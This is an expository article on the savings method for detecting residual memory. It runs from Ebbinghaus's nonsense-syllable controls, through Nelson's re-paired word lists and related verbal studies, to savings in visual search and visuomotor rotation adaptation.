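The pattern was the same, but every saving was smaller. Ebbinghaus thought that expectation might have inflated the first set, or that curiosity might have lowered the second, since he kept wondering which version of a list he was learning. He combined the results because the two errors would run in opposite directions.

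The blinding was only partial, because Ebbinghaus still knew that each second-day list was a rearrangement of one he had learned the day before and could have expected some saving on all of them. But he didn't know which version he was learning, so expectation is a poor explanation for the differences in saving between versions.

The figures after the ± signs are probable errors, an older measure of uncertainty. If he had repeated the experiment many times, about half of the averages would have fallen within that distance of the true value. The equivalent 95% range for the shuffled lists runs from a loss of about 30 seconds to a saving of about 45 seconds. So familiarity and practice together could have saved him some time, but probably no more than about a tenth of the 420 seconds he saved on unchanged lists.

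The result for seven skipped syllables is the weakest. Ebbinghaus considered it fully proved because the saving of 42 seconds is six times its probable error, but that calculation compares the saving with zero. To show that old links produced it, he needed to compare it with the saving on the shuffled lists, which contained the same syllables without those links. The difference is 36 seconds, with a probable error of about 15, and according to his own table of errors, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. With one syllable skipped, the difference from the shuffled lists is 131 seconds, more than six times its probable error.

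### What his controls left out

Ebbinghaus tested the shuffled lists at only one interval, 24 hours. He had no such control in his forgetting experiment. He compared relearning each list with learning it the first time, and he did not learn new lists on the relearning day to check his speed.

He came closer to testing this in his experiment on repetitions, which used new lists as a baseline. When he had read a set of lists only 8 or 16 times, he did not recognise them the next day, but he still learned them 103 and 192 seconds faster than new ones, respectively. Savings are meant to reveal this kind of faint memory. But he had learned the new lists on other days, so a general speed-up of about 9% on the test days could account for the smaller of these savings.

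The rest of the experiment makes it unlikely that he was learning everything 9% faster on the test days. A straight line through his seven average relearning times reaches 1,277 seconds at zero readings, almost exactly the 1,270 seconds he took to learn new lists. With a general 9% speedup, the line would have ended near 1,165 seconds.

Averages like these can hide large changes from one day to the next. In the tests of 1879–80, Ebbinghaus took 1,112 seconds on average to learn a set of eight new lists, but half of his times differed from that average by more than 76 seconds. When he relearned a set faster than he had first learned it, part of the difference could have been due to having a good day. He dealt with this by repeating his tests many times, which works only if good days are no more common in the second session than in the first.

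Ebbinghaus was also the only subject, and he warned that his results had "primarily only individual significance". Murre and Dros showed that another person's forgetting curve has much the same shape, but they too compared relearning each list with first learning that same list, so their replication does not test whether the savings were specific. The evidence that general effects added little comes from one exceptionally practised man, who had less to gain from further practice than almost anyone else.

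## How do new items learned in the same session isolate the surviving trace?

Ebbinghaus learned no new lists on the days when he relearned old ones. In 1971 Thomas Nelson published a design that includes new items in the relearning session. It also tracks each item separately, so an experimenter can examine only those a person has forgotten.

In the first session, a person learns 16 to 20 pairs of a two-digit number and a noun, such as 56–CAR. The experimenter doesn't mention a later test. Several weeks later, the person returns, looks at each number and tries to give its noun, with no time limit. Any pair they miss counts as forgotten.

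The experimenter then keeps about half of the forgotten pairs intact and swaps partners at random among the rest, so someone who missed both 44–BOOK and 96–CHAIR might now study 44–CHAIR and 96–BOOK. These *re-paired items* are the new-item control because they link familiar parts in new ways. The person studies the old and re-paired pairs once, in a single shuffled list, and takes another test. Savings in this design are the percentage of old pairs recalled minus the percentage of re-paired pairs recalled.

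Shuffling the old and control pairs together gives both the same practice and warm-up, and making the control pairs by exchanging partners among the original pairs controls for familiarity. A person may forget which noun went with 44 but still remember that BOOK was on the list. If the control pairs used nouns from outside the list, only the old pairs would have this advantage, and people could do better on them even if no link had survived. Ebbinghaus's shuffled lists worked on the same principle.

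Because the control pairs are also made from forgotten ones, the experimenter avoids comparing hard old nouns with average new ones.

Nelson's score is easier to compare with recall and recognition than savings in trials is, because all three measures in Nelson's design are percentages of items. Groninger and Groninger quote Robert Crowder, who asked in his 1976 textbook how anyone could compare 50% savings in relearning trials with six items recalled out of ten. But the size of Nelson's score also depends on how easy the list is, so a difference of 13 percentage points does not mean that 13% of a memory's strength survived. If people learned 95% of new pairs in one trial, even a strong trace could add no more than five points.

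### Thirty-five students and twenty pairs

In 1978 Nelson reported savings for pairs that people could neither recall nor recognise. This was surprising because earlier comparisons had suggested that recognition was the more sensitive measure. Groninger and Groninger suspected that his procedure favoured savings over recognition, because people do better on the kind of test they have prepared for. His subjects had learned the pairs by practising recall, and the test after relearning was also recall.

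They therefore reversed the bias. Their students learned 20 number–noun pairs by recognising the right noun among five, and they dropped each pair from the list once the student had recognised it with some confidence. The most important final test was recall, which the students had not practised. To hide the purpose of the study, the experimenter followed the learning session with a reasoning test and described it as one of a series.

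Thirty-five students came back after two, three or four weeks. They tried twice to recall each noun, in case they remembered a word the second time that they had missed the first. Then they matched all 20 numbers with all 20 nouns on a sheet. This avoided the extra study that an ordinary multiple-choice test might have given the old pairs by showing each correct pair again among a few alternatives.

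The students failed to recall 81% to 86% of the pairs, with little difference between delays. They could still match about one in seven of the pairs they had not recalled. The experimenters exchanged partners separately within each of three groups: pairs the student recalled, pairs the student only recognised, and pairs the student missed on both tests. They then presented the whole list once, at five seconds a pair. The table gives the percentage of forgotten pairs that the students got right after this single trial.

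| State of the pair before relearning | Test after relearning | Old pairs | Re-paired | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither recalled nor recognised | Recall within 8 seconds | 38.3 | 25.3 | 13.0 |
| Neither recalled nor recognised | Recall without a time limit | 38.3 | 31.3 | 7.0 |
| Neither recalled nor recognised | Recognition | 46.0 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Recognised but not recalled | Recall within 8 seconds | 60.0 | 27.3 | 32.7 |
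| Recognised but not recalled | Recall without a time limit | 65.0 | 40.9 | 24.1 |
| Recognised but not recalled | Recognition | 62.5 | 43.2 | 19.3 |

The first row is the most important. Students learned a quarter of the re-paired items in one trial, with all their practice and whatever warm-up they had. They learned 13 percentage points more of the old pairs, and that difference depended on having studied the same links weeks earlier. With 248 old pairs and 249 re-paired ones, the 95% range for the difference is about 5 to 21 points if every pair counts as a separate observation. Pairs learned by the same student are not really separate, so Groninger and Groninger also calculated a score for each student, and the average was reliably above zero on all three tests.

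Without a time limit, the old pairs' lead in recall was smaller and only just statistically significant. The old pairs gained nothing from the extra time, while the re-paired ones gained six points. Part of the old pairs' lead in the first test may therefore have arisen because students had learned some of the new links but could not produce them within eight seconds. Because the untimed test came second, the gain could also reflect a second attempt.

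Savings were much larger for pairs that the students still recognised. This would be expected if relearning builds on what is left of the original trace, because a stronger trace needs less additional study to reach the point of recall. Groninger and Groninger suggest another explanation. A student who first learned 49–MONEY might have thought of the gold rush of 1849. Weeks later, the number alone no longer brings the gold rush to mind, but seeing 49 and MONEY together does, and the student can use the old connection again. Under both explanations, the savings are specific to the pair.

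### Translations and pictures

Nelson's doctoral student Colin MacLeod used a different sort of control. In an experiment described in *Bilingual Episodic Memory* (MacLeod, 1976), 23 students of French learned 20 number–word pairs, half with English words and half with French. Five weeks later they recalled about 36% of the words. MacLeod began this second session with a short practice list to reduce warm-up effects.

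Each student then studied a new list once. Some numbers kept their original word, some were paired with its translation, and others with an unrelated word from outside the first list. For numbers whose original word they had forgotten, students then recalled 70% of the original words, 59% of the translations and an average of 38% of the unrelated words. The advantage for words with the original meaning was clear, but recall did not differ reliably between the original words and their translations.

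The unrelated words were new, so familiarity could explain part of this advantage. A student might remember that HORSE was on the first list without remembering its number. The translations only partly answer this objection. A student who had learned HORSE had not seen CHEVAL in the experiment, but remembering that something on the list was a horse could make either word easier to learn. Only swapping numbers among words from the first list makes the control words as familiar as the words that keep their numbers.

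MacLeod also asked the students to recall the original words again after the relearning test. Savings for meaning were still reliable for words they could not recall, though much smaller than for words they could. So the students were not simply recovering the old word during study and then translating it.

MacLeod's *The Six R's of Remembering* (2013) summarises later experiments, published in 1988, that extended the method to pictures. He found savings for words, line drawings and photographs, including items that people had failed to recognise before relearning. But the savings appeared only when the test after relearning was recall, not recognition. He took this as a sign that relearning may make a memory easier to retrieve.

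This conflicts with the 12.3 points that Groninger and Groninger's students saved on recognition. The results may differ because those students had originally learned by recognition, and their matching test was hard enough to leave plenty of room for a difference. Both sets of experiments found savings in recall, so the disagreement casts little doubt on that result. But a researcher who finds no savings with one kind of test should try another before deciding that nothing is left.

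### Greek heard in infancy

New items are even more useful when there is no first learning time to compare with. The psychologist Harold Burtt read passages of Sophocles in the original Greek to his son from the time the boy was 15 months old until he was three. He read each passage daily for three months. *Original Greek Read to Infant in Lengthy Test of Memory* (1932) covered the experiment in Science News that November.

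Burtt's son never learned to recite the passages as an infant, so Burtt had no L to put into Ebbinghaus's formula. Instead, when the boy was eight and a half, Burtt had him memorise some of the old passages along with new ones from the same source. He needed an average of 317 repetitions for the old passages and 435 for the new, a saving of 27%. Burtt repeated the test with different passages when his son was 14 and again at 18, and reported the results in 1937 and 1941. The saving had fallen to 8% at 14 and was practically gone at 18.

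An eight-year-old memorizes far better than a toddler, but this helps equally with old and new passages, as does any general familiarity with the sound of Greek. The decline in savings is also evidence against the possibility that Burtt happened to choose easier passages for the early readings. If all the old passages had been easier, the boy should still have learned them faster at 18. But each test used different passages, so chance differences in difficulty could have affected the results at one age more than another. Burtt, who was both the experimenter and the boy's father, also knew which passages were old.

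### A list from 1954

The longest interval comes from Richard Atkinson, a psychologist who had trained 84 people on fixed sequences of adjectives for his doctoral research in 1954. A drum showed one word every two seconds, and each person tried to call out the next word before it appeared. Atkinson scored the answers as they came, so he had to know the sequence perfectly.

Maxcey and colleagues had Atkinson, a co-author, relearn some of the words 67 years later. He learned a list of 12 adjectives on one day and 14 on another. Half the words in each list were in their old order and half were scrambled, so every word was old and only the sequence could differ. Over 15 trials, he correctly anticipated an average of 2.9 words in the old order and 1.6 in the scrambled order.

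His colleagues did not tell him how they had constructed the lists. He assumed that only some of the words came from his dissertation, and while learning he did not notice that any of them were old, so the difference is hard to attribute to extra effort on the familiar sequences. Maxcey and colleagues suggest that links between successive words may have survived because he would seldom have met the same adjectives side by side in the intervening years, although he must have met each word many times.

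A single subject can give firm evidence about himself if he does enough tests, as Ebbinghaus did. Atkinson did only two sessions, with six or seven words in each order per session. A few words that happened to go well together could have produced the gap. Maxcey and colleagues call the result anecdotal but suggestive and report no significance test. The result makes savings after 67 years plausible, but gives little information about how often they occur or how large they are.

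### Interference from the old link

Re-pairing can make the savings for old pairs look larger than they are. If some memory of 44–BOOK survives, seeing 44–CHAIR may bring BOOK to mind and make 44–CHAIR harder to learn than a truly new pair.

Suppose that, without this interference, Groninger and Groninger's students would have recalled 31% of the re-paired items instead of 25.3%. Then about 7 points of the difference would be the benefit of having learned the old link, and the other 6 would come from interference lowering the control score. To produce the entire difference, interference would have to have prevented the students from recalling about a third of the new links they would otherwise have recalled.

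Even then, the experiment would have detected a memory, because the number 44 can interfere with learning CHAIR in this way only if something of its link to BOOK remains. Interference therefore casts much more doubt on the measured size of the savings than on the conclusion that a trace exists. An experimenter can accept this bias when testing whether people have forgotten a link completely, but can't ignore it when comparing how much remains after a week and after a year.

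A stronger old link should interfere more, so re-paired items should be hardest to learn when people still recognised or recalled the original pairs. The published results allow a rough check of this. Groninger and Groninger made such interference less likely to distort their main comparison by re-pairing numbers and nouns only within each of the three groups. If a student still knew 40–SHIP, for example, SHIP could not become the new partner of a number whose noun the student had forgotten.

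The data within their groups show no sign of the expected pattern. Students recalled 27.3% of the re-paired items made from pairs they had recognised, against 25.3% of those made from pairs they had not. In the experiment with French and English, students learned an unrelated word for 38% of the numbers whose old word they had forgotten. MacLeod's figures for numbers whose old word they still knew average 41%. In both studies, people learned new partners slightly better where the old memory was stronger.

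Both comparisons are confounded, because people remember more of the easier items and students with good memories contribute more items to the remembered group. Either effect would make new learning look better in that group and could hide some interference. The first comparison also includes only 44 re-paired items from the recognised pairs. Still, large interference should have been visible, and faint links are unlikely to have seriously impaired new learning when intact ones impaired it so little.

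An experimenter could measure interference more directly by adding new numbers paired with new nouns, which have no old partners. If people learned these pairs faster than the re-paired items, interference would be the likely reason. The check would be conservative, because the re-paired items have the advantage of familiar numbers and nouns.

### New items that benefit from the old trace

The opposite error occurs when a surviving trace of the old item helps a person learn the new one. The control then includes some of the savings it is supposed to exclude.

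Nelson, Fehling and Moore-Glascock (1979) tested which new words benefit in this way. Participants learned pairs such as 56–CAR, forgot them, and then studied the same number with a related word. Participants showed savings for words linked to the old one by category, but not for synonyms. MacLeod describes the pattern from an earlier, unpublished report by Nelson and Fehling. Someone who had forgotten 56–CAR would learn 56–VEHICLE or 56–BUICK faster than 56 with an unrelated word, but would have no reliable advantage with 56–AUTO. Opposites and common associates of the old word did not help either.

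The result seems strange because AUTO is much closer in meaning to CAR than VEHICLE is. Perhaps the remaining trace preserves the kind of thing the word referred to but not its finer shades of meaning, though that does not readily explain why a synonym would fail to show reliable savings. Repeated failures to find such savings also do not prove that synonyms have none. Still, apparent similarity is a poor basis for choosing control items, because it does not reliably predict whether an old trace will help.

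The choice of new items can greatly change the measured savings. MacLeod's students recalled 70% of the original words they relearned and 38% of the unrelated ones, a difference of 32 points. If he had used the French translations as his new items, because the students had never studied those words, the difference would have been only 11 points, and he might have concluded that little had survived.

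Random re-pairing can create the same problem by accident. If CAR and VEHICLE are both on a list and a person forgets both, VEHICLE may end up next to CAR's old number. Lists of unrelated nouns prevent this, and MacLeod took a similar precaution by assigning each number two words with no obvious connection in meaning. Overlap in meaning makes savings look too small, so a positive result still stands. The overlap is more serious when a study finds no savings, because a trace that helps both kinds of item equally will not show up at all.

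### Are the old and new items equally hard?

Failed items are a biased sample. In an invented example, half the words on a list are easy and half are hard, and people learn 50% of the easy words and 20% of the hard ones in one trial. An average fresh word then has a 35% chance of being learned. If 70% of the words a person has forgotten are hard, and no trace of them remains, the person will relearn only 29%. Comparing them with fresh words would give savings of minus six points, so a real trace that added six points would show up as zero savings.

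MacLeod's experiment was open to part of this bias. He kept the forgotten numbers and gave some of them new words, so a difficult number affected every condition. But the student had already failed to recall the old words, whereas the unrelated words had not been tested this way. This would have reduced the savings he measured, while familiarity with the old words would have increased them. His figures can't show which effect was larger.

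Nelson's design takes both numbers and nouns from the failed pairs, but it doesn't control for the difficulty of linking them. Someone might find 44 and BOOK easy enough separately, yet be unable to think of anything that connects them. They are likely to forget 44–BOOK, and if it returns unchanged, they face the same obstacle again. If it returns as 44–CHAIR, they get a new chance to find a connection. The re-paired items would then be slightly easier on average than the old ones, so the 13 points that the students saved may be an underestimate.

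To remove this bias, an experimenter would need to know how hard each pair is for people who have never learned it. Different groups could learn different versions of the list in the first session, so that 44–BOOK is old for one group and new for another. This makes the old and new pairs equally difficult overall before anyone forgets them. But once the experimenter keeps only the pairs each person has failed, the old pairs again include a disproportionate number of difficult ones. Testing the same selected pairs on other people who had never seen them would show how large this bias is.

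Classifying items as "forgotten" creates a further selection problem, because a person may fail to recall something on one attempt and succeed a few minutes later. MacLeod tested his students again at the end of the second session. In some cases, they had since studied an unrelated word with the same number and had received no reminder of the original word. They now recalled the original or its translation in nearly a fifth of those cases, after failing to do so earlier.

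Savings on such items are still item-specific, but they are weaker evidence that relearning can uncover memories too faint for any test to detect. Groninger and Groninger reduced the problem by giving two recall tests and a recognition test before relearning. Stricter tests leave fewer remembered items in the forgotten set, but the items that remain are also harder, which is another reason to build the control from the same set.

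### Recognising old pairs during relearning

A mixed list gives every item the same study time, but people can still divide their attention unequally. If they notice that a pair is old, they might keep rehearsing it when a new pair appears. This would help the old pair and hurt the new one, and both effects would widen the difference between them. They might instead decide that an old pair needs no more work and spend its study time on new pairs, which would shrink the difference.

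Just before relearning in the 1980 experiment, the experimenters told the students that some pairs would be old and some new, which gave them good reason to look out for old pairs. In the critical group, the students had recently failed to match the number and noun, so they were less likely to notice that a pair was old. They could still have noticed, because 17 and DOCTOR side by side may look familiar to a person who could not pick DOCTOR out of 20 nouns.

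As with interference, a memory must exist before it can have this effect. The numbers and nouns were equally old in both kinds of pair, so only a trace of the link between them could make the old pairs stand out. But if learners paid extra attention to the old pairs, savings would still be a poor measure of how much the trace itself had shortened the learning.

Atkinson's relearning is useful despite its small size because he did not notice that any of the words were old. A larger experiment could ask people after the final test which pairs they believed were unchanged, then check for savings among the pairs they took for new. Excluding the noticed pairs would probably also remove the strongest traces, so the remaining savings would be a conservative estimate. A simpler precaution is to avoid mentioning old items in the instructions.

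### Choosing control words for a forgotten language

Outside the laboratory, researchers have usually not supervised the first learning, which makes it difficult to study savings in people who once knew a foreign language. De Bot and Stoessel (2000) applied the savings method to German speakers who had learned Dutch as children and had not used it for decades. Hansen, Umeda and McKinney (2002) applied it to people who had learned Japanese or Korean as missionaries.

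In such studies, nobody has a complete record of the words a person used to know, so researchers have to infer them from old textbooks, the person's former level or how common a word is. If a third of the supposedly forgotten words were never known, those words can't contribute any savings, and the average will be about a third too low.

Re-pairing would be awkward because it would mean teaching people wrong translations of real words. The control words therefore have to be new to them, and each source of such words has its own bias. Rare words from the same language are often longer or have less familiar meanings than the everyday words a person learned first. They would be harder to learn even for someone who had never learned the language, which would inflate the savings. The person may also have once known some of them, which would reduce the savings.

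Invented words are certain to be new, but they need to follow the sound patterns of the language. Otherwise, the old words will have an advantage unrelated to remembering them individually. A person who has lost all their Dutch vocabulary may still find Dutch-sounding words easy to pronounce and hold in mind. If the control words sound equally Dutch, that general knowledge helps with both sets, so it doesn't affect the difference between them.

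Related languages cause another problem. A German speaker who has never learned Dutch can guess that *huis* means "house" because it resembles the German *Haus*. If more of the old words than the new ones can be guessed this way, people will seem to remember words they are only guessing.

Testing people who have never studied the language can show how much the old and new words differ in difficulty. In an invented example, former speakers recall 60% of the old words and 35% of the new ones after one study trial, an apparent saving of 25 points. People who never studied the language recall 45% and 35% of the same two sets after one trial. The old words are therefore 10 points easier even without prior learning, which leaves 15 points to attribute to memory.

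Comparing former speakers only with people who never knew the language is less informative, because the groups may differ in talent or motivation, and former speakers may have kept general skills. Sometimes it is the only option, particularly when the first exposure was in infancy. *Early development of abstract language knowledge* describes two such comparisons. In the first, English-speaking learners of Hindi who had heard the language only as infants distinguished its consonants better than classmates with no early exposure. In the second, adoptees from Korea did not differ from their classmates in perceiving Korean sounds after about two years of study.

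The timing of the test may explain part of the disagreement. A surviving trace gives the learner a head start, but other learners may catch up over two years of lessons. Nelson's design avoids this by testing after a single study trial, when most of the new items are still unlearned and even a small head start can be detected.

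## Do relearned skills reflect memory of a particular task or better learning in general?

A researcher can swap the partners in forgotten word pairs, but a skill such as searching or reaching has no parts that can be swapped as easily. The nearest equivalent to a new item is a second task of the same kind. When Denis Cousineau returned to visual search after 22 years, he practised with his old shapes and then, as the second task, with new ones.

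The shapes were circles with four spokes. Each display held one, two or four of them, and Cousineau had to decide whether a target was present. Four shapes were always targets and another four were always distractors. He was rarely wrong, so Maxcey and colleagues measured his speed by his average response time and his *search slope*, the extra time he took for each additional shape. Slow key presses raise the average but not the slope, because they add the same delay to every display.

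With the old shapes, his average response time began at about the level of his twelfth original search session and soon approached its old final level. His search slope was close to its final level from the start. He had kept nearly all of his ability to search for those shapes but had lost some speed at other parts of the task, which Maxcey and colleagues think people may have to relearn on each new occasion. With the new shapes, he had to improve again on both measures, despite the general gain described earlier.

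Comparing his times on the old and new shapes with his times when he first learned the task separates the general part of his gain from the specific part. In an invented example, he takes 900 milliseconds per display as a beginner. After 22 years, he starts at 650 with the old shapes and 800 with the new ones. His total gain on the old shapes is 250 milliseconds. The general part is 100 milliseconds, because he is that much faster even with new shapes, and the other 150 come from his practice with the old ones.

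Retraining on the old shapes should have helped Cousineau with the new ones, so the specific part of his gain may be larger than the comparison suggests. The general part is less certain, because the new shapes may have been easier to tell apart than the old ones. He had also seen the old shapes occasionally while preparing publications, although he had not practised searching for them.

Maxcey and colleagues suggest why so much of the skill was specific to particular shapes. Beginners compare shapes feature by feature, but with practice they come to see each shape as a unit. They also learn to treat the four targets as a single category, and a target may begin to attract their attention automatically. None of this learning applies directly to shapes they have never seen.

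### Reaching with a rotated cursor

Most research on savings in motor skills uses simpler tasks. In one, a person reaches for a target without seeing their hand, guided by a cursor on a screen. The experimenter rotates the cursor's path by, say, 30°, so that a straight reach sends the cursor off to one side. Over tens of trials, the person adapts by reaching to the other side of the target. In force-field experiments, a device pushes the hand off course and the person learns to resist the push.

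When the experimenter removes the rotation, the person at first misses in the opposite direction, an error called an *aftereffect*. Further practice brings their reaches back to normal, a stage called *washout*. The person shows savings if they then adapt to the same rotation faster than before. According to *A context-free model of savings in motor learning* (2026), people sometimes also perform better from the start of the second exposure.

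A person can reach normally after washout and still retain a trace of the earlier learning. *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning* (Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr, 2006) models adaptation as the sum of a fast process and a slow one. After a short washout, the slow process might still push the hand 8° to the right while the fast one pushes it 8° to the left. The person reaches straight because the two cancel, but the fast process fades quickly, and the slow one then speeds relearning.

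This is a residual trace in the classic sense, but a long enough washout should remove it. People still show savings after washouts that should have returned both processes to zero, so researchers have looked for other explanations.

### Repeating a movement that worked

Huang and colleagues (2011) proposed that people remember hand movements that succeeded and return to them when their usual movements fail. They trained people on a 25° rotation and later on a 25° rotation in the opposite direction, moving the target so that the same hand movement was correct both times. People adapted faster the second time.

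*Crosstalk Between Auditory and Visual information in Motor Learning and Savings* (2026) used a similar design but changed the feedback from sight to sound. People could not adapt at first with only sound to guide them, but after learning with a visible cursor, people did adapt when sound replaced it. The paper's explanation is that they remembered a hand direction that had previously been rewarded. The sounds may have contributed nothing, because losing the reward at the end of each movement might have been enough to make people return to that direction.

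### Learning more from familiar errors

Herzfeld, Vaswani and colleagues (2014), in *A Memory of Errors in Sensorimotor Learning*, argued that people remember the errors they made and learn more from them when they meet them again. They started from a standard model in which a person's estimate of the disturbance, x, changes after each trial n:

x(n + 1) = a·x(n) + η·e(n)

Here e is the error, a is the fraction of the estimate that carries over to the next trial, and η is the person's sensitivity to error. A residual trace would be a value of x that had not returned to zero. A rise in η would speed up learning, like the factor g in the earlier equations.

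Herzfeld and colleagues added that η can differ from one error to another. In their model, sensitivity to an error rises if the next error is in the same direction and falls if it is in the opposite direction. Someone who has practised under a steady disturbance will therefore learn faster, but only from errors similar to those they have already made.

The model makes an unusual prediction. Removing a −30° rotation produces the same kind of error as introducing a +30° rotation, so the washout from one should prepare a person for the other. Herzfeld and colleagues gave groups of ten people different experiences before testing them all on a sudden +30° rotation:

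| Experience before the test | Faster than beginners? |
|---|---|
| +30° introduced suddenly, then washout | Yes |
| +30° introduced gradually, then washout | No |
| −30°, then sudden washout | Yes |
| −30°, a short wait, then washout | No |
| −30°, then gradual washout | No |

The wait worked by letting some of the adaptation fade, which made the aftereffects smaller. People who had practised only the opposite rotation therefore learned the +30° rotation faster only if their washout had included large enough errors. General practice at the task cannot explain this, because the groups that waited or had a gradual washout also practised.

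Large, sudden errors also make people notice a disturbance and think about how to counter it, so deliberate strategy might explain the same results. *Perturbation Variability Does Not Influence Implicit Sensorimotor Adaptation* (2024) gives some reason to prefer that explanation. It compared people's responses to errors of the same size before and after an intervening error. Under the model, the second response should be stronger when the intervening error is in the same direction, but recent errors did not affect automatic, or *implicit*, adaptation.

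### Remembering where to aim

A person who notices that the cursor veers left can deliberately aim to the right. Recalling that solution takes time, so Haith, Huberdeau and Krakauer (2015), in *The Influence of Movement Preparation Time on the Expression of Visuomotor Learning*, tested whether savings disappear when people have little time to prepare a movement. Fourteen people adapted to a 30° rotation on two successive days, with a brief washout at the end of the first. They began each reach on the last of four tones. On most trials they could see the target for 1.5 seconds before moving, but on a fifth of trials the target jumped to the other side about 300 milliseconds before they had to move.

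When people had time to prepare, they compensated about 10° more in the early trials of the second day than in those of the first. When the target jumped and they had to hurry, they adapted gradually and at the same rate on both days. Only ten people had enough usable hurried trials for this comparison, so it could have missed a small saving.

Morehead, Qasim and colleagues examined the strategy more directly in *Savings upon Re-Aiming in Visuomotor Adaptation* (2015). After a washout, people relearned rotations of 45° and 60° faster, but not rotations of 15° or 30°. In another experiment with a 45° rotation, people compensated by an average of 10° over the first six trials of the first exposure and 26.8° over the first six of the second. The experimenter then told them the rotation was off for two trials and asked them to aim straight at the target. Their compensation dropped by about 30°,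 to 4°.

Morehead and colleagues also asked people to say where they were aiming before each reach. With a 45° rotation, people compensated by 28° more early in the second exposure than early in the first, and changes in their stated aim accounted for 24° of this increase. The remaining 4° was not reliably different from zero, though a group of ten is too small to rule out a minor implicit contribution.

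In another experiment, the cursor turned red on rotated trials. When the red cursor returned after washout, people immediately compensated by 19.4° more than when they first saw it. They had not yet made an error in the new block, so faster learning from errors cannot explain the difference.

Morehead and colleagues point out that "savings" is then something of a misnomer, because people probably never forgot the strategy. They stopped using it when the rotation ended and resumed when the rotation returned. In Nelson's design, by contrast, people had first tried and failed to recall the answers to the forgotten word pairs. Washout restores normal behaviour, but it does not test whether a person could still produce the old behaviour if asked.

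Haith and colleagues, Herzfeld and colleagues and several other groups found savings with a 30° rotation, but Morehead and colleagues did not, and the reason is still unclear. Participants in the Morehead study seemed to aim away from the target at 30°, but by about the same amount in both exposures. Morehead and colleagues suggest that differences in equipment or instructions may have affected how people understood the task.

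### Learning what rotations have in common

Practice can also teach people about a whole family of tasks. In *Motor Task Variation Induces Structural Learning*, Braun, Aertsen and colleagues (2009) gave one group 800 trials in which the cursor's rotation changed every eight trials to a random angle between −90° and +90°. The average rotation was about zero, so learning only the average would not have helped. Yet this group then adapted to a fixed +60° rotation faster than people who had practised with a normal cursor.

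The group had encountered rotations close to +60° during training and might have remembered them. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a third group with just as many rotations near +60° and −60°, but mixed them with distortions that also stretched and skewed the cursor's movements. That group adapted to +60° more slowly than the group trained only on rotations, and its initial reaches improved even more slowly than those of people without any such training. Earlier exposure to rotations near +60° was thus not enough to speed up learning.

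Braun and colleagues explain the benefit as a narrower search. A person who knows that the disturbance is a rotation only has to find its angle, while someone who expects any combination of turning, stretching and skewing has to find several values. Braun, Mehring and Wolpert (2010), in *Structure learning in action*, compare this with a machine whose hundred dials must move together in a fixed relation, so that one extra dial could control them all. They see the same process in Harlow's monkeys, which learned the rule shared by every pair of objects.

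They distinguish this from a general rise in the speed of learning, which would help with any task. They cite a study in which practice with rotations helped people learn sequences, a task that shares little structure with rotations. Learning-to-learn can therefore be narrow or broad, and a control task reveals only improvement it shares with the original task.

### A different rotation as the control

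All of these explanations predict that people will relearn the same rotation faster, so faster relearning does not distinguish between them. For example, *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* (2026) uses a single model to reproduce savings from re-aiming, greater sensitivity to errors and other sources. A researcher can learn more by changing the direction of the rotation. For each kind of knowledge, the table shows the result to expect if a person retained only that kind.

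| What the person retains | Opposite rotation, same target | Opposite rotation, target moved so that the old hand movement is correct |
|---|---|---|
| A successful hand movement | Starts in the wrong direction | Faster |
| Sensitivity to particular errors | Faster after a sudden washout | Faster after a sudden washout |
| Where to aim relative to the target | Starts in the wrong direction | Starts in the wrong direction |
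| How rotations work in general | Faster | Faster |

Huang and colleagues' result fits three of the table's four rows, because washing out the first rotation could have produced the same errors as the second. Their experiment provides strong evidence that memory of a fixed aim isn't the only source of savings, but weaker evidence for memory of a movement.

Morehead and colleagues changed both the direction and the size of the rotation. One group adapted to an anticlockwise rotation of 15° and another to one of 45°. After washout, both groups faced a clockwise rotation of 30°. Because 15° had produced no savings in the earlier experiments, the 15° group served as the baseline. On the second trial, nine of the ten people in the 45° group moved in the wrong direction, making their error larger. They soon reversed, and over the whole block they learned the new rotation faster than the 15° group.

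The wrong turn looks like memory of the old task, either of an aim or of a hand movement. The faster learning afterwards cannot come from the old solution, because that solution was wrong for the new task. The same people therefore showed both a specific memory and a more general benefit within a few trials. If Morehead and colleagues had averaged only the first few reaches, the two effects could have cancelled out.

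Greater sensitivity to errors might explain the faster learning, because washout from the large anticlockwise rotation would have produced clockwise errors. This sensitivity does not explain why people first moved the wrong way. Morehead and colleagues think practice with the 45° rotation had made people more willing to try and adjust a strategy.

*Task errors drive memories that improve sensorimotor adaptation* also found a flexible and an inflexible component. People practised correcting their reaches when the target moved, without any rotation of the cursor, and this helped them adapt to rotations they had never experienced. When they had plenty of time to prepare, the practice helped even if the rotation required a correction in the opposite direction to the one they had practised. With little time, they relied on fixed responses to particular targets, which did not adjust to the new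 direction.

Comparing relearning with learning an opposite rotation, however, makes the specific savings look too large, because the old adaptation interferes with the new one. In the experiment by Braun, Aertsen and colleagues, people who had trained with a normal cursor had more trouble with −60° after learning +60°. Interference from old partners can have the same effect when words are re-paired. Comparing relearning with learning a rotation in the same direction but of a different size makes the specific savings look too small, because learning 45° helps people learn 90°.

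Including a group of beginners helps distinguish memory of a particular task from better learning in general. If people trained on another rotation learn the test rotation faster than beginners, they have gained something that transfers. If people relearning the test rotation are faster still, part of their advantage depends on having practised that rotation. Herzfeld and colleagues included all three groups, but they compared each trained group with beginners. Those comparisons don't show how much more people benefited from having practised the same rotation than from having practised its opposite.

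### When relearning is slower

Automatic adaptation can even be slower the second time. Avraham, Morehead and colleagues (2021), in *Reexposure to a sensorimotor perturbation produces opposite effects on explicit and implicit learning processes*, separated people's deliberate aiming from their implicit adaptation to a 45° rotation. The faster relearning came entirely from aiming, while implicit adaptation was weaker than before. Implicit adaptation also weakened on reexposure with *clamped feedback*, where the cursor misses the target by the same angle however the person moves, and the experimenter tells them to ignore it.

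Implicit adaptation alone would give a negative savings score, but this does not mean that people had forgotten everything. *Interference Underlies Attenuation upon Relearning in Sensorimotor Adaptation* (2025) attributes the slower relearning to competition between memories of similar movements. Long practice with a normal cursor also slowed people's *first* adaptation to a disturbance. Washout, the procedure that returns people to baseline, includes such practice, so it may itself make relearning harder. Poor relearning can therefore reflect memory of what happened during washout.

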